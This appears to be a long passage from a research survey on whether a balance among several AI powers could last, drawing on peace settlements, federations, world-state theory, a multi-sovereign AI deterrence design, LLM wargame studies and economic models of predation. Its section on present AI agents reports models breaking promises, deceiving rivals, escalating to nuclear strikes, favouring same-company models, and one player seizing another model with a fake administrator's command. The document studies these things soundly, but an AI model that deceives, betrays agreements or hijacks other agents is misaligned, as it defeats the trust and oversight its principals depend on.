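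Werner and Yuen's evidence on battle outcomes and outside pressure covers some of what such controls could miss. Lo and colleagues tested many other explanations alongside regime change, including international institutions, information revealed during the war, later shifts in power and past conflict. But a victor can usually replace a government only after a crushing defeat, so part of the effect they attribute to the new regime may be due to the defeat. Werner's earlier study has less of this problem because the shifts in power she measured came after the signing. Governments can foresee some of those shifts, though, and write the terms to account for them.

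Caplan reports that research on civil wars has not produced a consensus about what makes peace endure either. He cites a study by Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild in which settlements lasted longest after long conflicts, in countries that had previously been democratic, and where the agreement included territorial autonomy for threatened groups and third-party security guarantees. The result for long conflicts is consistent with Werner and Yuen's view that fighting reveals which terms are realistic, but it could equally reflect exhaustion.

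The evidence that a settlement's terms must change with the balance of power for peace to last is stronger than the evidence for any particular treaty clause. Even the stronger evidence comes mostly from wars between smaller states, because great powers have fought each other too rarely for separate statistics.

### What would carry over to AI powers?

Exhaustion after a war might not help keep the peace between AI powers. The governments of 1815 were reluctant to fight again after most of a generation at war, and if Mueller is right, a similar reluctance did much to keep the peace after 1945. An AI system that had rebuilt its losses would have no grief or fear left over from the war. States with human leaders would still have both, though fewer of their people would have died if robots had done the fighting.

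The Concert weakened as the generation that had fought Napoleon left office. An AI could keep its records of a war indefinitely and never retire, so it might preserve rules like Schroeder's for much longer. But it may not share the dread of war that made people stick to those rules, so it would keep them only while they served its goals.

Domestic politics shaped the 1919 settlement more than it shaped the others. American senators voted down the peace treaty and let the guarantee to France lapse, while German politicians won votes by promising to tear up the treaty. An AI acting for itself would have no senate or voters, but a state using AI would still have both unless a small group had taken control of it.

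A victorious AI could go further than any occupying army by rewriting the loser's goals. Puppet regimes become less reliable as leaders and interests change, while a rewritten AI's new goals might never change. But the victor would have to be sure the rewriting had worked, and it could rewrite only a rival it had already defeated.

Ikenberry's institutions depend on members having much to lose by leaving. West Germany did, because it relied on American troops and on trade with its allies. An AI power that could rebuild its supply chains within months would have much less to lose. Demilitarised zones might also become much less useful, because they give warning of tanks, which have to cross them, but little warning of a cyberattack.

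Any rivals, with or without human leaders, would face the problem of keeping a settlement's terms in line with a shifting balance of power. Germany took about sixteen years to go from disarmament to reoccupying the Rhineland, and its neighbours still failed to agree on a response. The Concert of Europe took nine years to settle the status of Belgium. If AI powers could overtake one another in months, they would need a way to renegotiate within weeks, or limits on growth that gave them more time.

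## Can alliances, federations and security communities last between anarchy and a single authority?

Even a good peace settlement leaves its signatories separate, so they have to renegotiate whenever their relative strength shifts. Some states have gone further and given up part of their independence to one another. Their experience is the best evidence on whether rival powers can stay between complete independence and a single authority.

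### What the members give up

| Arrangement | What members give up | What they keep | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | The freedom to stay out of certain wars | Their armies, laws and foreign policy | France and Russia from 1894 |
| Confederation | Some decisions, which a common council makes | Taxes and most troops | The United States from 1781 to 1789 |
| Security community | Preparing for war with one another | Full legal independence | Norway and Sweden today |
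| Federation | Foreign policy, most armed force and usually the right to leave | Many domestic matters | Switzerland since 1848 |

Allies decide for themselves when their promises apply. Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it stayed neutral in 1914 and attacked Austria-Hungary the next year. A confederation has common institutions, but they depend on the members. The American Congress of the 1780s could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, and the states often failed to pay. A federation taxes and governs citizens directly, so it can act even when a member objects.

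Security communities are hard to place on this scale because they depend on what states expect of each other rather than on the treaties they have signed. Greece and Turkey have come close to war several times since both joined NATO in 1952. Nobody expected Sweden to fight Norway, even though Sweden stayed out of NATO until 2024.

### Peace without a common government

The political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues made the idea of a security community prominent in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957). They used the term for a group of people who are confident that they will settle their disputes without fighting, as Adler and Barnett explain in *Security Communities* (1998). The members of an *amalgamated* security community were once independent but now share a government, as the American states do, while those of a *pluralistic* one keep separate governments.

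An essay on E-IR quotes Deutsch's finding that pluralistic communities are "somewhat easier to attain and easier to preserve". His group thought they needed only compatible political values, governments that respond to each other's needs without violence, and members whose behaviour the others can predict. They listed many more conditions for amalgamated communities. Norway and Sweden have tried both kinds. They shared a king from 1814 to 1905, quarrelled for much of that time, and have got on better as separate countries.

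Deutsch thought trust grew out of contact. Through trade, migration, tourism and student exchanges, people would gradually come to count foreigners as part of "we". To see whether a community was forming, his group compared contact between societies with contact inside them. If trade between two countries doubled while trade within each tripled, the countries would be drifting apart by this measure.

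Adler and Barnett object that Deutsch counted transactions but missed the relationships that grow out of them, and that he neglected state power and international organisations. They also quote the realist Stephen Walt, who doubts that a shared identity can prevent war, because family quarrels are often especially bitter and loyalties can change quickly.

It is also hard to tell whether community explains the peace, because western Europeans stopped preparing to fight each other while American troops were protecting them from a common enemy. Cases elsewhere help a little. Adler and Barnett's book covers South America, where states had a long record of fairly peaceful relations before western Europe did. One chapter traces how the United States and Canada became a security community between 1871 and 1940. Canada has been safe for generations beside a neighbour it could not defeat, but the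 trust took about seventy years to develop.

Such a community also protects only its members. A study by the EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, argued that lasting peace was already taking hold in the parts of central and eastern Europe that the Soviet Union had dominated. Countries there that joined the EU and NATO have since stayed at peace with one another, but Russia, which joined neither, invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.

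### Federation as a bargain under threat

William Riker's *Federalism* (1964) explains why independent states would accept a common government. Riker described federation as a bargain between politicians. Those who offer it want more territory or resources, usually to face an enemy, but cannot or do not want to conquer their neighbours. Those who accept it give up some independence because they also fear an outside enemy or hope to share the gains from expansion. He thought no federation would form unless both sides had these motives.

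Alfred Stepan later objected that some countries, such as India and Belgium, became federations to hold themselves together. His objection matters less for rival powers, which have no common country to preserve.

In *Uniting States* (2011), Joseph Parent argues that states unite voluntarily only when they all face a severe and lasting threat about equally and leaders can use a crisis to win support for union. He compares two unions that lasted, Switzerland and the United States, with two that broke up, Sweden-Norway and Gran Colombia.

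Gran Colombia united what are now Colombia, Venezuela, Ecuador and Panama during their war of independence from Spain. Spain's main army in South America surrendered in December 1824, and by 1830 Venezuela and Ecuador had left the union. Norway entered a union with Sweden in 1814 after losing a short war. It kept its own constitution, parliament and army, but Sweden ran foreign policy for both countries. In 1905, after a long dispute over whether Norway could have its own consuls, the Norwegian parliament ended the union. Norwegians then voted for separation by 368,208 to 184. Both countries mobilised troops but did not fight.

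Switzerland and the United States survived partly by defeating members that resisted, so these unions were only partly voluntary. In 1847 most of the Swiss cantons went to war with seven Catholic ones that had formed a separate league. The war lasted less than a month and killed about a hundred people, and the winners introduced a federal constitution the next year. The United States fought a far bloodier war to stop eleven states from leaving.

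Voluntary unions between states are very rare. Most large states grew through conquest, royal inheritance or colonial rule. Tanganyika and Zanzibar formed Tanzania in 1964 and are still together, but Egypt and Syria stayed united for only three years. No two modern great powers have united voluntarily. Britain offered France a complete union in June 1940, as the German army advanced, but the French cabinet rejected it.

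These unions are the closest human parallel to AIs merging their goals, but the people of each member state keep their own aims and can later change their minds.

Riker's bargain could reduce the number of powers and still leave more than one. Suppose three states armed with superintelligence have strengths of 45, 30 and 25. The two weaker ones might unite because they fear the strongest, which would leave two powers with strengths of 45 and 55. Those two would have no outside enemy to push them into a union. The only substitute would be a danger to both, such as an AI that had escaped everyone's control.

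### A union without a monopoly of force

Some unions leave force outside central control. Deudney (1995), in *The Philadelphian system*, argues that the early United States was not a state, because the federal government had no monopoly of legitimate violence, and not a system of states, because its members had too little autonomy to count as independent. He calls this a *negarchy*, an order that guards against both war between its members and despotism at the centre.

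The American states had their own militias, while the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers in 1860. When farmers in Pennsylvania rebelled against a whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington had to call out the militias of four states. Each state also had two senators, whatever its size.

The arrangement lasted 72 years, nearly twice as long as the peace among the great powers after 1815. It depended partly on a balance between slave states and free states, which Congress preserved in 1820 by admitting Missouri and Maine together. The three states that joined during the 1850s were all free. In 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying any slave states. Seven states left before he took office, and four more followed after he called for 75,000 militiamen.

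The US constitution did not say whether a state could leave, and Americans lived with their disagreement over this until several states tried to leave. Dividing the armed forces had protected the states from the federal government, but it also helped both sides in the Civil War raise armies quickly. The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* describes the links between the United States and other industrial democracies after 1945 as a second version of the American system. Those countries could withdraw without a war, as France did from NATO's military command in 1966.

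### Is a world state inevitable?

The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks all these arrangements are unstable in the long run. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he predicts a world state with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and guesses that it will exist within a hundred years. Its members could keep their own cultures, economies and even armies, but could not refuse its decisions about the use of force.

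He expects two forces to produce it. States compete for better weapons because nobody protects them, so wars become more destructive. Individuals and groups also want recognition, by which he means a secure status as someone with rights, whom others may not kill at will. He does not think destructive weapons would be enough by themselves, because nuclear powers can deter each other and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty.

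The argument has five stages:

1. States treat one another as enemies. Strong ones conquer weak ones, whose people later rebel if the conqueror denies them recognition. Equally strong ones wear each other out until they agree to recognise each other.
2. States accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars. As weapons improve, the wars cost more, and citizens press their governments to stop.
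3. A worldwide security community settles disputes peacefully. It has no protection against a member that turns aggressive, perhaps after a revolution.
4. States promise to defend each other. If A and B are at peace and C threatens B, A has a reason to help, because a victorious C would become its neighbour. But any state can still leave and rearm.
5. States hand control over organised violence to a common authority, which can enforce everyone's recognition.

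Wendt admits that the last step is the hardest, because great powers can already protect themselves and would lose privileges. He answers that ever more destructive weapons will spread to small states and groups such as al-Qaeda, and that middle-sized powers will unite to balance the great ones. He concludes that the great powers would eventually be safer if they accepted a common authority.

Shannon and Wendt (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, debate whether an inevitable outcome leaves room for human choice. Wendt argued in 2003 that people can choose how and how quickly they reach the outcome, but not what it is. A chapter in a later book, *Emergence of World Statehood*, describes his account as more dynamic than those in the 1940s debates, but calls the status of the recognition story unclear and leaves the outcome open.

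The theory is also hard to test. Wendt allows for setbacks and expects that progress will always make up for them, so almost any period of war or fragmentation fits his prediction. He suggests computer simulations and the history of existing states as partial tests.

AI could weaken Wendt's argument. Great powers would have little reason to join a world state if AI improved their defences faster than it helped small states to threaten them. If the powers were AI systems, they might not care about recognition, and Wendt says that without a desire for recognition, fear of destructive weapons does not make a world state inevitable. He also expects a despotic world state to collapse because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition, but struggling would not help subjects who had no means of resisting.

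### What would a union of AI powers need?

If AI powers wanted a union without a ruler, they would have to keep military force divided among several members. Separate armies would not be enough if all their weapons ran on an AI supplied by one member or a central body, because a hidden instruction in that AI could disarm them all at once. Each member would need AI that it had built or could thoroughly check, and enough computing power to run it.

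A right to leave would protect members from a hostile majority. Norway in 1905 and Britain in 2020 left their unions without a war, and neither departure endangered the members that stayed. But an AI power that left would keep any software and research the others had shared with it. If the rules required six months' notice, and an attack took four months to prepare but a defence took eight, the departing member could strike before its membership ended and before the others' defences were ready. Inspections would therefore have to continue until those defences were finished, which would make leaving much less attractive to a member that distrusts the inspectors.

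The smaller members would also need protection from the largest one. Virginia, the largest American state in 1790, had about 19 per cent of the population, so it could not dominate the rest. Prussia had about three-fifths of the people in the German Empire of 1871. The constitution gave it only 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, but that was enough to block any amendment, and the Prussian king was also the German emperor.

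Fast growth could make a union's largest member dominant, turning a Virginia in the early United States into a Prussia in the German Empire. Suppose four members have 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent of the union's strength. If the largest doubles its strength every year and the others take two years to double theirs, it will be stronger than all the others combined in less than two and a half years. Voting rules alone would not protect the smaller members for long, so a union of AI powers would have to limit such differences in growth or share the technology behind them.

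### A design with several hands on the switch

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign deterrence" shows what these requirements might mean in practice. States would create an international organisation that concentrates most advanced AI chips in a few secure sites. The organisation would develop AI there, share the resulting technology among members, and monitor how they use it. As trust grew, members would regain control of more of the computing power, under quotas that took account of population and need.

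The organisation could punish a violation by cutting off a member's access to its best models and, in serious cases, to computing power. If the organisation failed to act or became a threat itself, about 30 per cent of the members could vote to shut down data centres remotely. As a last resort, any state with the means could fire missiles at the data centres, which would be built far from people to limit casualties.

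The low threshold is meant to stop a few large states from shielding a dangerous project. Suppose each of ten members has an independent 50 per cent chance of voting to stop such a project. At least three would vote to stop it about 95 per cent of the time, but the six needed for a majority would do so only 38 per cent of the time. False alarms would still be rare. If each member had a 5 per cent chance a year of mistakenly wanting a shutdown, three or more would want one in about 1 per cent of years.

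Real governments do not vote independently, though, and a bloc could blackmail others by threatening a shutdown. If every member of the United Nations had one vote, the 58 smallest could reach 30 per cent while representing less than 1 per cent of the world's people. If votes followed population, India and China together could reach it.

Hidden computing power is a weakness here, as in the MIRI draft. The proposal estimates that the capability of the same hardware may rise about tenfold a year, so a secret project with a thousandth of the computing power behind today's best systems could match them in three years. The organisation would have better systems by then, but the secret project might still be able to do great harm. The proposed response is to bring smaller and smaller projects under the organisation's control, which would require ever more intrusive inspections.

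The missile threat may not last either. The organisation is supposed to use its AI to speed up defensive military technology. If it succeeded, it could probably protect its data centres from the missiles meant to keep it in check. The members would then depend on off-switches that the organisation, with the best AI in the world, might be able to disable.

The design gives members little right of exit. If a state left with its chips, the others might switch them off or bomb them. If these threats worked, no member could leave unpunished, so the arrangement would be close to a singleton, even though its members shared control of the off switch. Otherwise, it would be a confederation that the strongest members could ignore.

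Getting the leading powers to join may be harder than designing the organisation. The proposal takes its early structure from the European Coal and Steel Community, which went from a French announcement in May 1950 to working institutions in August 1952. But the Community's six founders shared a fear of the Soviet Union and relied on American protection, and West Germany had no army. The United States and China share no such enemy, and the United States would have to give up its lead. The author suggests that states such as France and Britain could put pressure on them by announcing in advance which AI developments they would treat as threats, with responses that might escalate from trade restrictions to missile strikes. That could start the war the union is supposed to prevent, and the author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

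## How do present AI agents behave when they can attack, ally or bind themselves?

States and their unions are an imperfect guide to how AI systems would treat one another. Researchers have therefore had language models play national leaders, generals or contestants in games where they can fight, form alliances or commit themselves in advance. None of these models is a power or a superintelligence, but the games let researchers observe how AI systems behave, which theorists have to assume.

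### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games in which each side led one of two nuclear-armed states, loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and separately chose what they would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

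Tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser option that the simulation's random accidents turned into full-scale war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

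The results differed sharply between games with and without a deadline. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Claude won all six without a deadline but only two of six with one. A known final turn removes the reason for restraint, as it does in a treaty that rests on retaliation. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

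In every game that set a rising state against a declining one, the models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted, much as Powell's theory of preventive war predicts. However, their instructions included the line "this opportunity may not come again", so they may have been repeating the prompt as much as reasoning about power.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won the game. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but those losses did not count directly towards the result. If a player cares only about winning and one side must lose, Fearon's bargaining range disappears. The lack of concessions is therefore weaker evidence of aggression than it seems, although it is still striking that no model made even a token concession in 21 games.

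In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) ran 54 matches between pairs drawn from 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Each side tried to destroy the other's base, with tanks or a nuclear weapon, on a map it could only partly see. Nuclear launches decided 85 per cent of the matches. The models sent each other many messages, but they accepted only 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires and 1 of 14 offers of peace.

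A win was worth 3 points, a loss nothing, and peace 1 point to each side. A player with a chance *p* of winning could therefore expect 3*p* points from fighting, which is better than peace whenever *p* is above one-third. If every fight has a winner, war yields 3 points in total and peace yields 2, so war in this game adds a point instead of wasting resources. At least one of the two players also has a chance of one-half or more, so they can never both prefer peace.

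Mutual destruction scored nothing, which might have made peace more attractive, but it happened only if both sides launched in the same turn. Launches were secret, and a player whose base had been destroyed could not retaliate, so the match lacked the threat of a second strike that deters real nuclear powers. Ricci attributes the one-sided launches largely to these rules, not to the models failing to understand deterrence.

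### Alliances and broken promises

In a game with more than two players, a model needs allies it may later have to attack. The board game Diplomacy is the usual test. Seven players negotiate in private, with nothing to enforce their agreements, then submit their moves simultaneously. The first to control 18 supply centres wins.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, measured how often models kept their word. They followed four models through eight games each, always playing France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another checked whether France's next moves kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent, with the other two in between. The rate depended heavily on what a model had promised:

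| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

The models kept promises to leave someone alone much more often than promises to help. Duffy and colleagues suggest that they kept the promises that required the least sacrifice. Some of the broken promises to help may have been mistakes, because supporting another player requires a valid order, and models in the main benchmark submitted invalid orders 6 to 14 per cent of the time. The judge was also fallible. In a check on 50 messages, differently configured copies of GPT-4o agreed with one another 84 per cent of the time.

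Alliances may also have restrained the strongest player. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even as its army grew. When the researchers banned messages, its lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1, on scores of around 40. This fits their earlier suspicion that friendships made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory.

In a separate test, a player surrounded by enemies sent messages to win them over. One method was to try to take control of the recipient with a fake administrator's command to obey. This worked about as often as the best ordinary form of persuasion and shifted allegiances by more than twice as much. The only target was Mistral Small, so stronger models might not fall for it. If they did, a power could use messages to achieve some of what would otherwise require military force.

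People do not seem clearly more trustworthy than models in these games. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four-player contests on a map like that of the board game Risk, with a secret objective for each player. Forty people played 82 games against models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families, and the researchers ran many more between models alone, over 1,100 in total. The models kept 70 per cent of their agreements and the people 65 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 78 per cent, significantly more than the people, even though it sent deceptive messages in 31 per cent of its negotiations.

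When the researchers told an agent to deceive where necessary, its share of wins rose from 22 to 33 per cent, while the share of agreements it kept fell from 71 to 62 per cent. But its opponents received no warning and could not remember earlier games, so it never had to deal with a reputation for lying. An agent that could not negotiate won only 12 per cent of the time, so alliances were valuable even though nobody could enforce them.

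None of this shows how often a world of many powers would end up with one. The instructions in *Cooperate to Compete* state that only one player can win. In *Agent Island* (2026), Murphy ran 999 games in which seven models voted one another out until two remained, and the eliminated players then chose the winner. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 per cent, whereas equally skilled players would each have won about 14 per cent. That is good evidence that one model can outplay the rest, but the rules guaranteed a single winner.

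### Commitments that a rival can read

Agreements in these games were not binding. The closest test of binding agreements comes from experiments in which models write programs that read each other's code, as in Tennenholtz's theory.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first checked whether models could understand such programs. They gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time. It was still right 84 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with gibberish, so it was evidently following the logic rather than recognising famous strategies by name. Still, a power that misread one rival in eight would be reckless to disarm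 because of what it read, and these were short programs, far simpler than a neural network.

The researchers then had agents built on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played ten runs of ten rounds. After every round, the agents saw their opponent's last program and could rewrite their own.

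The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. By then the agents had seen how their opponents behaved, and they could adapt their own code between rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple programs that returned cooperation for cooperation. Reading code therefore mattered most before the players had any history together, and two powers considering disarmament for the first time are in a similar position. But a program bound its agent for only one round, whereas powers that disarm might have no chance to revise their agreement.

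Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a harder game, players moved around a grid and could take another player's coin, gaining one point while the owner lost two. There, the pure score-maximisers took over from any starting mixture. Readable code made cooperation possible but not certain in the first game, as the theory would suggest, and failed to protect it in the second. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suspect that the second game was harder because a program has to handle movement as well as reciprocity.

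Agents can also make readable commitments in ordinary language. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in prose, including conditions such as sharing only with those who share, and a separate language model carries them out. The commitments hold because the players cannot override that model, so the method depends on a neutral third party, which two rival powers would lack.

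AI may also help provide stricter guarantees. Duclaux and colleagues used an agent built on Claude models to write some of their machine-checked proofs about how pairs of their toy programs would behave. Because a computer can verify such a proof, rivals who distrust each other would not need to trust whoever wrote it.

### Do agents built on the same model cooperate more?

If copies of a model reliably sided with one another, the number of separate powers might depend on how many different models existed. *Agent Island* offers some evidence that models favor others from the same company. When the two finalists came from different companies, voting models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support the one from their own. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and 3.7 points for Anthropic's, though the Anthropic result could be chance.

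The players had anonymous names, so a voter could have recognised a model from its own company only by its style. It may also have favoured arguments like its own without recognising which model made them. No model appeared twice in the same game, so the result applies to different models from the same company, not to identical copies.

Payne's tournament included games between copies of the same model, but only one for each model. The game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and one copy had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory. The contrast may be weak evidence about the models, because it rests on single games in different scenarios. But the Claude game shows that sharing a model is not enough to keep copies at peace when they are told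 to lead rival states.

Copies with a common task may behave differently. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, many OpenAI agents acted together, which is evidence that copies of one system can behave as a single actor. The difference probably comes more from the instructions than from the models, so a developer that sold the same AI to two rival governments could not assume that the copies would refuse to fight each other.

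Even closely related models can behave differently if their training differs. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) placed agents in a network where each repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its neighbours. Levels of cooperation differed markedly between model families, and also between variants of related models whose alignment the researchers had altered.

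### How much depends on the set-up?

Small changes to a prompt can have larger effects than a change of model. In the Diplomacy experiments, the small model Devstral, playing as France, won 3 of 10 games with the original instructions and 9 of 10 with new ones that called its units "conquistadors, not castle guards". In Payne's simulation, one state's leader was described as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so a model that acted erratically in that role was partly following its instructions. Payne answers that each model kept its own style whichever state it led, which suggests that the role explains only part of its behaviour.

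Calling something a game may encourage ruthlessness. O'Neill and colleagues found that models lied and betrayed their partners during games, although they would refuse to do such things if asked directly. An AI system handling a real crisis might be more careful, or it might treat the crisis as another game, particularly if its developers had trained it on thousands of games.

The models also have nothing lasting to lose. *Age of LLM* started a fresh copy of the model each turn and gave it the current board, the results of its last move and a record of the messages. The model carried nothing into the next match, so it had no reason to keep agreements for the sake of later dealings. An AI power with its own goals and resources would have a future to protect, which could make it more willing to keep agreements, or more willing to strike first at a rival that threatened it.

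*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of Diplomacy without a single winner. Players earn points each year equal to their supply centres minus their military units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. A player with six centres and six units earns nothing, but if it disbands four units it earns four points a year, as long as nobody attacks. Running the same models under both these rules and the standard ones would help show whether they favour conquest itself or try to win whatever game they are given.

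Any such result might soon be outdated. In March 2025, *SPIN-Bench* reported that only three of the models it tested, o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o, could finish even a minimal version of Diplomacy. By August, Duffy and colleagues had much smaller models finishing full games, partly by describing the board more clearly in text. Payne expected newer versions to replace the models he tested soon, and he lists comparisons across model generations among future work.

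## In theory, can a balance among many powers last?

Most games that researchers have set for AI agents end with a single winner because the rules require one. Mathematical models of rivalry leave the number of survivors open, and some end with one power while others end with several. In one model, three of four powers expel the fourth and then stop.

Models with only two parties leave out alliances, which matter in many real wars. According to *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014), 40 per cent of the wars between 1823 and 2003 with more than 1,000 casualties involved more than two countries. In *Multilateral War Bargaining*, Krainin (2014) modelled three players and found that they always avoid war if they have no secrets and nothing changes over time. But Gallop (2016) built a different three-player model in which war can be unavoidable even when the players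 have no secrets.

### Why patient rivals might fight until one is left

Wiseman (2017), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, studied firms that can either share a market at high prices or start a price war. Economists had long known that patient firms can keep prices high together, because a firm that undercuts the others gains briefly and then suffers years of retaliation. But this result assumes that firms stay in the market forever, according to the UC3Nomics blog post *Firms not only produce and collude…. They kill each other…*. Wiseman let firms go bankrupt permanently. Under a condition explained below, sufficiently patient firms then start a price war almost immediately and continue until at most one is left.

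In the 1820s, for example, the Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, at one point carried steamboat passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan for free and gave them dinner, and its poorer competitor collapsed.

In Wiseman's model, each firm's financial strength rises and falls at random, and everyone can see it. Suppose two firms are in a price war, and each month each firm has a 10 per cent chance of dropping a level, from strong to weak or from weak to bankrupt. The equations in Wiseman's *Supplement to "When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?"* (2017) imply that a strong firm would outlast a weak one about 75 per cent of the time. If both firms were weak, each would win 47 per cent of the time, and the rest of the time both would go bankrupt in the same month.

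Either firm can wait until it is strong and its rival is weak, then attack. A sufficiently patient firm loses little by waiting, so it can secure almost 75 per cent of the market's profits on average. The two firms can't both have 75 per cent, so the one with the advantage attacks now, before the advantage shifts to its rival. The weak firm would gladly promise the strong one most of the future profits, but would break the promise after becoming strong itself.

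The condition for war compares this threat with an equal share of what the firms could earn together. Patient rivals must fight if, for each possible number of survivors,

best chance of winning × prize for the last survivor > joint earnings ÷ number of rivals.

A patient firm is more willing to fight a price war, because the war is temporary and the prize is permanent. Suppose winning takes five years, during which the firm earns nothing. If it values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's, a 75 per cent chance of winning the whole market is worth only as much as a secure 44 per cent of it, so the firm would rather have a secure half. If it values next year's profit at 99 per cent of this year's, the same chance is worth 71 per cent, and the firm would rather fight.

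Wiseman thought the model applied very naturally to countries with changing military strength. In *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, Krainin and Wiseman (2016) developed a version in which a country's strength varies at random but also depends on how much it consumes. In this version, if the countries are patient enough, war between some of them is inevitable and quickly spreads to the rest.

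This complicates the earlier argument that a gradual shift in power is safer than a sudden one. Powell doubted that differences in economic growth usually shift power fast enough to cause war. Wiseman replied that large, gradual shifts in the future could cause war now. In the eleven-period example, spreading A's decline over three periods kept the peace because B could give A the whole income during those periods. With twenty periods, A would get 12 from attacking at once and at most 3 + 17 × 0.5 = 11.5 from waiting, so it would attack. Powers that expected to last for millions of years might treat a century-long shift as sudden.

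### What would keep the peace in Wiseman's model?

Wars between states can do lasting damage, whereas the losses in a price war are temporary. If war permanently destroyed a third of the prize, two rivals would have to fight only if each could expect to reach a position with a better than 75 per cent chance of winning. If it destroyed half, even a certain winner would get no more than it would from splitting the original prize equally.

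With five rivals, an equal share is only 20 per cent, so even if war destroyed half the prize, a chance of winning above 40 per cent would satisfy the condition. But that chance is harder to get with more rivals. Wiseman gives an example in which two or four firms can cooperate but three can't, and Krainin and Wiseman also find that the number of countries has no consistent effect.

Rivals that want different things have less to gain from eliminating each other. Wiseman's example is two shops at opposite ends of a street, each selling most profitably to the customers nearest it. Together they can earn twice as much as either could alone, so they can share the street indefinitely. Two AI powers that wanted different resources would be in a similar position.

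Price wars are also pointless if bankrupt firms keep operating. American courts in the 1880s relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to attract business, so their rivals could not drive them out. A state with hidden nuclear submarines or an AI with secret backups might be just as hard to remove.

The threat of new entrants can also help a balance last. Suppose an outsider must spend 20 per cent of the prize to enter a market, and has a 40 per cent chance of defeating one established firm but only a 10 per cent chance of defeating three. It would challenge one firm but not three. Wiseman shows that this can give a group of firms reason to stay together, because a firm that eliminated its partners would face newcomers alone. Staying together is only one possible outcome, since the firms could still fight one another.

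If the firms are less patient, giving more of the profit to whichever is currently stronger can help sustain cooperation. In one of Wiseman's examples, cooperation fails under an equal split but survives if the stronger firm gets 90 per cent of the profit while their strengths differ. Krainin and Wiseman find that peace is also easier to sustain if countries are equally strong, or if something preserves the existing inequalities. Limits on growth could preserve those inequalities if the powers obeyed them.

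### Hegemony through luck

The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica, in Bisin and Federico's *The Handbook of Historical Economics* (2021), reach a similar conclusion without assuming anyone plans ahead. In their basic model, societies hold units of land, and at most one unit changes hands each period. A society's risk of losing land depends on how much it has, how well organised it is for conflict, and luck. Since land adds to strength, a society that wins becomes more likely to win again. In a divided region, the weakest society is always in danger of losing land, but a society that holds the whole region loses land only through bad luck.

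In the model, a society's resistance, *r*, is how hard it is to take land from it. If *ε* is the importance of luck, the society's chance of losing a unit of land in a given period is roughly *ε* to the power *r*. When *ε* is 0.1, a hegemon with a resistance of 2 loses land about once in 100 periods. If better forecasting and more reliable weapons reduced *ε* to 0.01, the same hegemon would lose land about once in 10,000 periods.

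The hegemon isn't permanent, because defeated ways of organising a society can return. Levine and Modica expect it to face many rebellions and invasions, most of which fail. Eventually one comes when the hegemon is weak and brings it down abruptly. In their model, one power rules most of the time, though not always the same one.

Strong outsiders can prevent one power from taking over a region. By outsiders, Levine and Modica mean groups that can intervene in the region but are hard to invade, such as the Mongols on the steppe or the English behind the sea. If outsiders are strong enough, a hegemon can lose land as easily as anyone else, and a divided region can last. By their count, hegemonies held for about 37 per cent of the two millennia before the industrial revolution in China, India and Europe, weighted by population. They use outsiders to explain why some regions stayed divided.

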